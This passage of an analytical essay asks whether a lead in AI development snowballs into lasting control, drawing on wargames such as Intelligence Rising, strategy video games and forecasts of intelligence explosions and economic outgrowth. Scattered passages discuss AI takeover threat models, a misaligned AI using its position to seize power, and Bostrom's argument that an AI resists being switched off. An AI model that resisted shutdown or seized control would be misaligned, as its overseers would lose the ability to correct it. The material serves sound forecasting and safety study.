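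The continents in Risk provoke attacks in much the same way. In Intelligence Rising, the more convinced the runner-up is that the leader's next step will be decisive, the more reason it has to attack first. Rivals who believe the third claim, that a lead turns into control, try hardest to stop the leader, so their belief can make the fourth claim false. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improved the ending, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave everybody a reason to hurry.

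Control of computer chips also led to conflict. In around a third of the more recent games, it was the main reason China acted against Taiwan, invading to seize the island's chip factories. The invasion set American companies back considerably and sometimes gave China more computing power. Overall, interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it.

Cooperation was difficult and fragile. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and the Chinese teams acted almost as a single team. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would keep its word, and usually at least one powerful party would not. The best outcomes came when players recognized the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on thorough inspections.

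Company teams spent much of the game telling governments that AI safety mattered, then neglected it as the end approached. In almost all the games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait, but no team delayed because of safety concerns. In some games, players paused earlier, before anyone reached the top of the technology tree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often prevented a catastrophe, but admit that such pauses may be less realistic.

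Comparing this with the patient leader in the Civilization V mod does not show that a large lead makes a leader careful and a close race makes everybody reckless, because the players also had different amounts of time. The Civilization player had hundreds of turns and nobody to worry about. The company team in Intelligence Rising was near the end of an exercise that takes an afternoon, and a team that waits on the last turn may never find out what would have happened.

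### The facilitator's odds

Many of these results follow at least partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act in advance. They report that governments were usually slow and reactive. The players could have done better, so the result partly reflects their choices, but the same players might have looked far-sighted under different rules.

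| Event in Intelligence Rising | How often | What in the game affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Several teams reach transformative AI on the final turn | Often | The facilitator can announce a breakthrough that all teams may use |
| A team steals models or research secrets | One of the most common events | Teams can act in secret, and dice help decide whether they succeed |
| The runner-up attacks the front-runner | In quite a few games | A team behind in research can be ahead in military or cyber power |
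| One side gains a decisive advantage before transformative AI | Not often | Teams can build up cyber power in secret |
| Rivals agree to slow down or build it together | In few games, with defections common | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will defect |
| A team delays deployment for safety | Never | The facilitator offers the choice in almost every game |

The first row matters most for snowballing. If the facilitator announces that somebody outside the game has published a key discovery, several teams can use it at once and the leader loses part of its advantage. The announcement is in effect a catch-up rule. The facilitator may have good reasons for it, since discoveries do spread. But because of the rule, the simultaneous finishes are not independent evidence that discoveries spread fast enough to keep rivals level.

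The table gives frequencies in words because Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly did not count. Three facilitators ran the 43 games and filled in a report form for only 17 of them. For the study, each facilitator reread their own forms and listed what they remembered, and the three then worked together to sort their lists into groups. They had also helped design the game, and they co-authored the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say it would be useful to compare their results with exercises that other teams design and run.

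The players were also unrepresentative of any wider population. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI risk. Players tended to be young, well educated, fairly affluent and from Europe or North America. They played China's leaders as more consistent than America's and at least as careful about safety, which shows how such people imagine the Chinese government but is much weaker evidence of what it would do.

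The choice of teams also limited the results. The companies in the game were giants such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that much smaller start-ups were developing the most innovative AI and the best products. Start-ups appeared in the game only as outside shocks, so no team represented some of the strongest contenders in the race.

The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly for drama and partly to keep world politics recognizable. By 2024, they were dismayed to find that the faster timetable had been surprisingly accurate. This is some evidence that their technology tree was realistic, but not that the odds they set for theft, sabotage or broken treaties were.

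Some research supports role-play as a forecasting method. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, in which both experts and novices were very bad at predicting decisions in real conflicts when they only imagined the other side's position. Groups who acted out the conflict predicted the decisions much more accurately. The researchers could check the predictions because they knew how the conflicts had turned out, but nobody knows how a race to transformative AI would turn out. Avin and colleagues also cite studies in which people given the same information judged it differently depending on their assigned role. In the Swap Game, too, people's beliefs depended partly on where they sat.

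The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, also runs a tabletop exercise about an AI race. It drew on such exercises when writing the scenario, so if players in a later session behave much as the scenario describes, the session and the scenario are not independent evidence, especially if the players have read the scenario.

Intelligence Rising may change what its players think about AI, but the evidence so far is the impression its facilitators formed from talking to them. The facilitators thought players often became more willing to believe that AI could transform society within a few years, and more modest about their own plans after rivals wrecked them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a separate study that uses surveys and interviews to measure such effects more rigorously.

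Many players would not accept it when a single company became so rich that it could effectively "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues are unsure whether these players were being realistic about markets or were unable to imagine something so unfamiliar, and they point to the East India Company as a precedent for such power. Playing the game again would not settle the question, because the facilitator decides how much control the company's money can buy.

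## Arguments from play to AI, and what the games leave out

The Cambridge mod and Intelligence Rising have AI in their rules because their designers wanted to teach people about it. Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon on the forum LessWrong, drew a lesson about AI from Factorio, a game about building factories. He first told the story in 2018, then retold it with a longer argument in October 2025 in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*.

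### An oil field in Factorio

In Factorio, the player crash-lands on an alien planet and has to build a rocket to get home. Working alone, the player advances from the Stone Age to the nuclear age by building mines and power plants, then machines that build more of them. The planet's inhabitants look like giant bugs and may be sentient. The factory's pollution provokes them, and they eventually attack.

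Arnold tried to be a considerate visitor. He switched to solar power as early as he could, and when he ran out of iron he looked for deposits with no natives nearby. Then he needed oil, and the only fields he had found were in the middle of a native colony. He stared at them for a few minutes, thinking how convenient it would be if the colony weren't there, and then spent a long time finding oil elsewhere.

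Meanwhile, one of his iron mines was too close to some other natives, who kept attacking it however well he defended it. He could easily have destroyed their small encampment. He even had the excuse that killing the rest of them quickly would be merciful, since so many were dying in the attacks. He didn't do it. He got distracted, and his character died.

Arnold concluded that even a well-meaning party finds it hard not to take what others hold when it is much stronger than they are. He was tempted himself, although he had "hippie-ish parents" and only wanted to go home. He expects the temptation to be stronger in real life, where people would be risking their own lives or the livelihoods of people they love.

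This is a claim about motive, or what a party does once it is far ahead, which Bostrom keeps separate from whether it has the power. The story isn't evidence that leads widen or that they don't, because no rival factory was growing alongside Arnold's. Even as evidence about motive it is mixed, since he never took the oil or destroyed the camp. He could be patient because nobody was racing him to orbit. The designers had also made conflict hard to avoid by having the natives attack polluters.

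Under the heading "Fictional vs Real Evidence", Arnold acknowledges that Factorio is a video game and that in real life he does not kill people and take their things. He then cites historical cases, including the American settlers who kept taking land from its inhabitants and, once they were secure from coast to coast, gave back some of it, though not very good land. He offers these cases as existence proofs that people with ordinary morals can treat weaker groups terribly. They don't show how often this happens, but they are much better evidence than the game, which mainly helps readers imagine being the empire.

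### When restraint costs growth

Arnold's 2025 essay starts from optimistic assumptions. It supposes that superintelligence arrives gradually and is fairly nice, and that people have time to test it and build defences against systems that try to seize power. Only alignment, the problem of making AI reliably want what its makers intend, remains partly unsolved. Arnold considers these assumptions very unrealistic, but argues that even if they were all true, most biological humans would probably die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years.

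Temptation alone would not lead to that result because, as Arnold says, an AI that felt as he did about the oil might edit itself to stop feeling that way. His answer draws on the economist Robin Hanson. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and some lineages will be "grabby", meaning that they try to get as many resources as possible. The grabby lineages will then have more resources and more descendants than the others, and their descendants will be grabby too. There is room for everyone while the solar system has unused material, but that material will eventually run out.

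Grabby lineages can overtake restrained ones by growing only slightly faster. If restrained lineages grow by 5 percent a year and grabby ones by 6, grabby lineages that start with 1 percent of all resources will hold half after about 485 years. Arnold expects AI civilization to move hundreds or thousands of times faster than ours. At a thousand times the speed, the same change would take about six months.

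This argument is about growth rather than snowballing, because the early leader loses. The restrained lineages start with 99 percent of everything, but a faster-growing rival overtakes them. If a lead did turn into lasting control, the nice AIs could use theirs to stop the grabby ones. Arnold accepts this and says they would have to act while they were still dominant.

Arnold's readers raised several objections. One thought the argument didn't need evolution, because humans ran the colonial empires and a big enough gap in power would be dangerous even with humans on top. Another said AIs might turn out to be aligned even without a solution that justified confidence beforehand. Arnold replied that he wasn't disputing that. A third pointed out that if a region of space could be defended perfectly, the slower lineages would survive there, though they would lose the rest of the universe.

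In the longest objection, a reader compared us to somebody in 1712 looking at the first industrial steam engines. That person could not have planned for electricity, nuclear weapons or Twitter, and a drastic attempt to secure a good future would probably have made things worse. The reader preferred to muddle through, partly because they feared who would control any central authority. Arnold agreed that nobody can plan that far ahead, but thought people could still rule out some paths.

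One commenter questioned his use of history, suggesting that if empires took more before decolonization than after it, moral reflection may have changed what powerful countries were willing to do. This is a good reply to the claim about motive but a weaker one to the claim about selection, unless those who reflect can also restrain everyone else.

### What the rules assume

Game designers tend to claim less for their games. Sid Meier, who designed the first Civilization, says that it offers at best a children's-book view of history, according to the essay *The Game of Everything, Part 10*. But players can absorb assumptions that nobody meant to teach. The table lists the main assumptions in 4X games and how each affects the five claims.

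| Usual 4X assumption | Claims it makes look stronger | Claims it makes look weaker |
|---|---|---|
| One mind directs an obedient empire | Gains bring gains; resources become control | |
| The ruler sees the whole empire clearly | Gains bring gains | |
| Goals are fixed and known | Resources become control | The outcome is settled before it is visible |
| The technology tree is written in advance | The lead widens, as the leader meets no dead ends | The lead widens, as research cannot speed up without limit |
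| Scores are visible | | Rivals cannot stop the leader; the outcome is settled before it is visible |
| Opponents are weak and rarely unite | The lead widens; rivals cannot stop the leader | |
| The game ends when someone wins | Resources become control; rivals cannot stop the leader | |

A 4X player makes every decision for several centuries, and the player's generals always obey. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even real dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads power through society. A real empire that doubles in size therefore doesn't necessarily double what its ruler can do.

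Kaj Sotala (2017), in *Fixing the 4X end-game boringness by simulating legibility*, suggests a game in which the ruler also cannot see the empire properly. The idea comes from the book *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how rulers made their countries "legible" by taking censuses, standardizing measures and making people adopt family names. Before that, a ruler might have had a poor idea of how many people there were or how much farmers could grow, and so of how much to tax them.

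In Sotala's game, every city would at first produce the same amount, because the ruler would know only the average. When the player developed a technology that made the empire more legible, the game would give each city its own terrain and harvests and reveal them. The player could then manage the cities more closely, but might find that the planned site for the next city was terrible. Further technologies would bring similar surprises.

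This would not necessarily stop a snowball. Seeing more makes an empire more productive, so the first player to reach these technologies gains another advantage. But seeing more also disrupts plans the player made in ignorance, and a big empire has more of those plans. Sotala wants early success to help without deciding the game. Whether his rules would achieve that depends on how large the surprises are.

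AI could make the 4X assumption of a single directing mind more realistic. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI workers could be copied and merged, so an all-AI company could coordinate in ways that human companies cannot. Thousands of copies of one model, reporting to another copy, would be closer to a single mind than any government has been. *AI-enabled coups* warns that such workers could be loyal to just one person. The copies might also share a fault, or agree with each other but not with their owner.

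Players know from the first turn what counts as winning, and more territory usually helps. Sotala would also change this, by gradually replacing conquest with economic competition and quality of life. A huge empire that failed to adapt would survive to the end but score lower than small countries resembling the Nordic ones. He credits Kalle Viiri with suggesting an existing example, the Colonization games, where the aim is to be the first colony to become independent. A big colony does well in wars against other colonies, but has more trouble building support for independence and defending itself when the home country attacks.

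Outside games, there may be no finish line. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander asks who won the race for electricity. Edison got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Alexander expects AI to be like the stealth bomber, where countries that were behind had slightly worse planes. He allows an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which a rival six months ahead could pull much further ahead overnight. Modeling AI as a game that one player wins assumes this exception, and whether AI fits it depends on how strong the feedback in AI research becomes.

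Technology trees also make progress look inevitable. Vice's *Civilization and Strategy Games' Progress Delusion* criticizes them for presenting history as a set path that ends with the modern United States. A fixed tree helps the leader, who never spends ten turns on research that fails. Real leaders lose time on dead ends that followers can then avoid. But the tree also limits the leader, because the designer has decided in advance how much research each step takes. Players cannot discover a way of doing research that makes all later research a hundred times faster, so an intelligence explosion cannot happen unless the designer writes one in.

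Players in a 4X game also start with very little. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA laboratories to make its own biotechnology. Such an AI could therefore skip the slow opening, when opponents have the most time to react.

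**Visible scores.** In most 4X games, players can look up who is ahead, but cultural and religious victories can take them by surprise. In *Donkeyspace AI Interview*, Soren Johnson tells Frank Lantz that these are a very unsatisfying way to lose, because a message suddenly announces that a nation you barely know has won. In Old World, computer nations can win only on victory points, which everyone can follow.

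A real AI race might have no public score. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, which could come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon build and release their own. Conquest might take years, but it would already be too late to prevent it. He adds that people could also lose influence gradually, with no single point of no return. Even a public score would help only those who checked it, and the language models playing Civilization VI often didn't.

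Fast expansion is usually safe in 4X games because designers make it so. Johnson told Lantz that computer opponents rarely punish it, partly because an early attack is hard to program and partly because players would hate being attacked that way. If such an attack succeeds, the player can reload an earlier save. Players still expand quickly against other people, but they know that leaving a new city undefended could let an opponent win.

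Computer opponents also have weaknesses that their designers regret. Johnson (2010), in *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola*, lists trust, betrayal, long-term investment and wars on several fronts as things they handle badly. In Empire: Total War, they could not coordinate ships and soldiers well enough to invade by sea, so a player who noticed could stop worrying about England's army. People who conclude from such games that rivals cannot stop a leader have mostly seen rivals that lacked the ability to do so. Real governments and companies are more capable, though they also sometimes fail to unite.

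A 4X game ends when someone wins, so the winner never has to defend what it has won. Arnold's lasting safeguard would have to stay stronger than every grabby lineage for as long as any existed, and be wise enough to leave harmless change alone. Several of his readers doubted that anyone should hold so much power.

Alexander worries less about who wins. He argues that if AI stayed aligned through such a transformation, there would be so much wealth that a ruler who wasn't a sadist would have no reason to oppress anyone, and there would be enough star systems to go around. This directly answers the oil field example, since nobody fights over oil when there is plenty for everyone. Arnold agrees about the early period, but expects the grabby to use up the surplus. Which of them is right depends on whether the winner can keep limits on growth in place.

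### The view from the leader's seat

Few people finish a 4X game after another empire has overtaken them, since anyone who is losing badly can start again. Johnson says that "there is no room for an AI protagonist in a single-player game". He gives the example of a human who is winning a war and then learns that it is over because the enemy's ruler has befriended someone at court. Many players would quit, although they would happily accept the same luck for themselves. In Old World, the computer nations start ahead, with several cities each, but this mainly gives the human somebody to overtake.

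As a result, players get a lot of practice at turning a lead into a win, but much less at working out what a weaker party can do when the stronger one no longer needs it. If winners tend to overrate their own skill, as in the Swap Game, this habit would encourage them to see those who fall behind as bad players. Vice makes this complaint about Civilization, arguing that its inclusion of the Poundmaker Cree, a Canadian First Nation, implies that everybody was playing the same game and the Cree were just worse at it.

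Even Arnold, who worries about the weaker side, imagines being the empire. Some of his readers imagined being the weaker side. One wrote about *Homo erectus*, an early human species that died out while competing with cleverer relatives. That reader compared people's best hope to the life of a family dog, which may be loved and pampered but has no say when the family moves to a city where the only good flats forbid pets.

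*Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* makes a similar comparison more systematically. It assumes that a superintelligence would be to us as an adult is to a child, an expert to a novice or a human to an animal, and asks what games it might choose to play with us. Some are friendly or help the weaker side learn, while others are about observation or domination. In a 4X game, both sides have the same kinds of cities and units, but an adult playing with a child can let the child win, change the rules or stop playing, largely regardless of the child's skill.

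History can also supply the missing viewpoint. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) compares humanity's possible position with that of Aboriginal Australians, whose institutions the settlers treated as negligible. It also describes how Hernán Cortés defeated the far more numerous Aztecs with a small force, using timing, terror and alliances with their discontented subjects. A 4X player comparing the two sides' totals would have expected the Aztecs to win. Cortés's few hundred men needed a lot of local help, but their victory still suggests that a party can take control without first leading in resources.

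The strategy game *AI War: Fleet Command* starts the player on the losing side, after machines have defeated humanity and put every planet under guard. According to the game's Steam page, the player leads a resistance so small that the AI has not noticed it. MobyGames' entry describes a measure called AI progress, which determines how large a force the machines send. Capturing too many planets, or the wrong ones, provokes an attack that the player cannot survive, while destroying data centres lowers the measure.

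This reverses the usual advice to grab land early, because each gain brings a stronger enemy. It also lets a routed player recover, but that offers little reassurance, since the designers made the machines inattentive to give the player a chance.

### Winning with AI and losing to it

In most 4X games, AI is a technology that a player researches. It might increase production or unlock a stronger army for whoever owns it. It cannot defeat the player, because the rules give it no aims. So even if all five claims were true of a country in the game, we still wouldn't know whether the country or its AI would end up in charge.

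A few games let the player's machines rebel. Stellaris has had machine uprisings since 2017, when its publisher, Paradox, described the rules in a development diary. An empire that relies heavily on robots risks an uprising once it has researched a technology called Positronic AI, and further AI technologies raise the risk. Banning sapient AI lowers the risk but makes the robots worse at producing energy and research. Giving the robots citizens' rights removes the risk entirely, but they then consume more and their former owners are angry.

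If the robots rebel, they take over several worlds, get a fleet and fight until one side annexes the other. The player can defend the old empire or switch sides and lead the machines. In the space game Sword of the Stars, rebellions are rare but devastating, according to TV Tropes. Players may be able to research a virus to use against the rebelling AI, or an upgrade that makes AI unconditionally loyal, but neither technology is available in every playthrough.

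These rebellions differ from the danger that worries most AI researchers who write about losing control. In Stellaris, the machines are most murderous if their masters have been cruel. Rock Paper Shotgun, explaining the ideas behind the Cambridge mod, says that the concern is competence rather than malice. It borrows an example from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which an AI has to fill a cauldron with water. The AI is only 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full, so it keeps using spare resources to become slightly surer. Treating this AI kindly would not help, because it has no grievance.

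In Stellaris, trying to dismantle the robots after the first warning signs may set off the revolt, a rule that is closer to these arguments. Bostrom likewise argues that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal if it were. But Stellaris always gives at least one warning, and Paradox promises that no uprising is ever inevitable. These rules are sensible in a game, though nobody can guarantee a warning or a way to prevent an uprising outside one.

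*bohemian's shortform* proposes a snowballing board game in which each player would run an AI company, raising money, hiring talent and building data centres. Under a rule similar to the Cambridge mod's, everyone would lose if any player built a misaligned superintelligence, so the players would probably have to cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. In both designs, the AI only ends the game and doesn't gather resources or make alliances as a rival would.

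Johnson doubts that AI should be treated as a player in its own right. He told Lantz that people might not be discussing the danger if James Cameron hadn't made a film about killer robots, and that models like ChatGPT have no goals and do nothing unless someone prompts them. The second point fits chatbots better than newer systems. The language models that played Civilization VI in 2026 acted for hundreds of turns, although their instructions gave them the goal of winning. Johnson also thinks AI should not have autonomous control of heavy weapons because it is unpredictable, a reason that applies whether or not it has goals.

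That advice conflicts with what a leader might want. *AI-enabled coups* predicts that competition will push armies to adopt autonomous weapons too quickly. A LessWrong commenter on the paper adds that anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust it and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI gets the obedient empire of a 4X game only if the AI is obedient, and a misaligned AI could use its position to seize power for itself.

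In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) applies this to competition between countries or companies. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. The horses might contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Hurrying may not be in the cities' interest even though they are all doing it, just as chess champions can play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

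A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that all the competitors are exposed to the same danger. If a rival's AI is misaligned, it destroys you too, and if it is aligned, the rival wins, so holding back seems to gain nothing.

A made-up example shows where the two disagree. Suppose two developers are each building an AI. An AI built in a hurry has a 50% chance of turning on everyone, and one built carefully has a 10% chance. If only one developer hurries, it always finishes first. If both hurry or neither does, each is equally likely to finish first.

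| | First developer wins | Second developer wins | AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Only the first hurries | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Only the second hurries | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Both hurry | 25% | 25% | 50% |

If each developer cares only about its own victory, the reader is right. Hurrying raises the first developer's chance of winning from 45 to 50 percent against a careful rival, and from zero to 25 percent against a hurried one. But suppose each would rather lose to the other than to the AI. A developer that values its rival's victory at more than a ninth of its own does better to be careful, as long as the rival is careful too. It still does better to hurry if it expects the rival to hurry, so it matters a lot whether they can check on each other.

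In an ordinary 4X game, the last column would be zero in every row. The only player to hurry would then win every time, and a player who cared about winning would have no reason to wait.

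## Models of an AI leader pulling ahead

In the example of the two developers, whoever finishes first wins. In practice, a developer that finishes a month early wins only if it can use the month to get so far ahead that its rival never catches up. Whether it can depends on how quickly its AI would improve and how much of the improvement its rival could copy.

### One project or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI leader could pull ahead in this way, online in late 2008 and in person in 2011. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, published both exchanges as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

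Yudkowsky thought that a single project might set off an intelligence explosion so fast that its AI could take over the world within weeks or even hours. Bostrom takes the same possibility seriously in *Superintelligence*. Past a certain point, such a project would hardly need the rest of the world, because nearly all its progress would come from its own AI.

Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with gears, which led to steam engines and then to railways through the work of many people over a long time. If AI develops like that, each project gets most of its ideas from others, and others learn its ideas, so no project gets very far ahead. A blogger at Econlib (2013) doubted that superintelligence was plausible at all, but agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and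 in many places, without giving the first one a dramatic advantage.

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress was gradual and widely shared. He supposed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could probably have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. With AI, a lead of about four months to three years might therefore be enough.

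Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints past customs officers. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would find secrecy easier, because it would have to protect one organization's work for a few years, whereas Britain had to protect a whole economy's for decades. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

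A few months later he found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress speeds up until the rival discovers 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months.

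Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the lead in time becomes much smaller.

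A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to take over the world would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. He replied that it might. He had assumed that the time needed for a decisive lead shrinks as progress speeds up. But if the leader's actual lead in time shrinks by the same factor, it remains the same fraction of the lead needed.

To gain a decisive advantage, the leader has to produce a large share of the progress itself. Kokotajlo guessed that 30 percent of the strategically important research would probably be enough if one company had that share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose view he had been criticizing, agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but thought this much less likely for a company. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not need to fight its government if it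 could gain control of it through lobbying and "maybe some skullduggery".

### When AI research speeds itself up

A company could produce a large share of all progress if AI did its research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes Eth and Davidson's (2025) argument about this possibility. Once AI can do all the work of developing better AI, a company could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These automated researchers could find better training methods and model designs for the company's existing chips, without waiting for new factories. If each software improvement speeds up the next, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

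Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Economists often describe the balance with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−d)·R^s

A is the quality of the software and R is research effort. The exponent s measures how much extra effort helps, and d measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research and better software means proportionally more research effort, A can replace R, and A then grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+s−d). This is the growth equation from the section on mathematics, with p equal to 1+s−d. Growth speeds up if p is above 1, that is, if s is greater than d.

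Researchers usually report the ratio s/d, which they call the returns to research, or r. If r is above 1, research progress outpaces the rising difficulty. If s is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. In that case, with r at 1.2, each doubling of software quality takes about 89 percent as long as the one before. With r at 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and the feedback dies out.

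To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They find that the software has probably improved faster, which implies that r is above 1. A follow-up paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates a chance of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one. Its median estimate of r is 1.2, but the range of 0.4 to 3.6 allows for either an explosion or a quick fizzle. The paper also forecasts that progress would immediately speed up by a factor of between 2 and 32 when AI takes over the research, whether or not it then keeps accelerating.

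Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI think these estimates rest on weak data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they estimate r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their central estimates are above 1, but so uncertain that r could easily be below 1. They mostly measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use a technique that came largely from research on computer vision.

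Another estimate of r is based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold a year. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software therefore improved slightly more slowly than effort grew, which makes r about 0.96.

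These calculations assume that both computing and staff keep growing. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of automated researchers would rise quickly while the supply of chips stayed roughly the same, and the researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if only a third of research effort comes from the researchers, the returns fall to a third of the original estimates, which brings all of them below 1.

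In a stricter form of this objection, thinking can replace computing power only up to a point. Davidson examines a standard economic formula for this limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. With one choice of parameters, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by only about 30 times. Progress could then not keep accelerating at any value of r, because the researchers would eventually all be waiting for experiments to finish.

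Eth and Davidson accept that experiments and training runs, which can take months, would slow progress. But they point out that better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past, so automated researchers might keep getting more experiments out of the same chips. Ho and Whitfill want to test this, perhaps by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group achieves. They also warn that the equation comes from studies of whole economies growing by a few percent a year. It places no limit on how many people can work on a problem at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost infinite progress in five minutes.

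A leader might pull ahead without an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. If only one company had automated researchers and they worked 30 times as fast as humans, it would make two and a half years of progress in a month. Its lead would depend much more on how soon its rivals automated their own research than on the limit to its speed.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Better software does not automatically produce more food, robots or weapons. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats an explosion in economic output as a separate question and cites work on it by Halperin and colleagues. In the Forethought essay that applies the hyperbolic formula to national output, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the software estimates, considers what such growth would mean for the balance between countries.

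Davidson imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. Today, an economy can spend its output on more machines but cannot quickly get more workers. With AGI, it could also build workers and spend the extra output they produce on building more. He thinks this feedback loop, together with those already in the economy, would make growth superexponential, although he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

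If every country grows according to the hyperbolic formula and none of them trade or share technology, the biggest economy eventually produces over 99 percent of the world's output. It could do this without attacking anyone or breaking international rules, but output would have to start doubling every couple of years or less. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks might be possible at the limits of technology.

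He then considers four objections. The first is that other countries can trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries, trading together, would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. He notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that similar growth would give the United States about 70 percent. This must mean that American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, since a 25 percent share cannot itself grow eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so as a bloc they would not need such growth.

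One objection is that no country is self-sufficient. The companies that supply the chip industry are spread across the world, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what they know. Davidson supposes that a sudden break would cut every country's output to a third. A country that produced more than half of the total before the break would still do so afterward, and could then outgrow the others. It might also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms.

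This depends on both sides losing the same share of their output when trade stops. If a leader with 60 percent of output lost two thirds of it, and the others lost half of their 40 percent, the two sides would be level. The leader might be more vulnerable, since the most advanced economy may need the most specialized parts. Davidson replies that even a large loss could be brief, because an economy that doubles every few weeks would soon recover. His reply holds only if growth is already extremely fast when trade stops.

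He finds **technological diffusion** the most convincing objection. Copying helped Japan and China to grow much faster than the United States for long periods in the last century. In AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph of how performance improved with more computing made similar systems much easier for others to build. Followers can also train their models on the answers of any model for sale, and take apart any phone or robot they can buy.

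Davidson expects the leader's own companies to spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by advising them. A superintelligent American AI might, for example, tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the work, much as sellers compete at the bargaining table in Civilization III, the Germans might keep most of the profit.

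To prevent this, a government would have to forbid sales that made its own country richer. Davidson doubts that the United States would do so as it is governed now, since excluding other democracies would make everybody poorer and conflict with many American values. He thinks a small group that had seized power might do so, especially if it used obedient AI to run the government and the economy. The United States and its allies might also try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing export controls on AI chips. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

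The last objection is that outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson doubts this would stop everybody. Members of a bloc might take the risk, or use AI to make promises they could not break. He puts more weight on a shared ideology, such as support for democracy, which would give members a reason to exclude outsiders but not each other. If the bloc were a single country, its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

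Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He does not know whether it would make that effort or how hard it would have to try. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, although in Intelligence Rising the runner-up quite often attacked.

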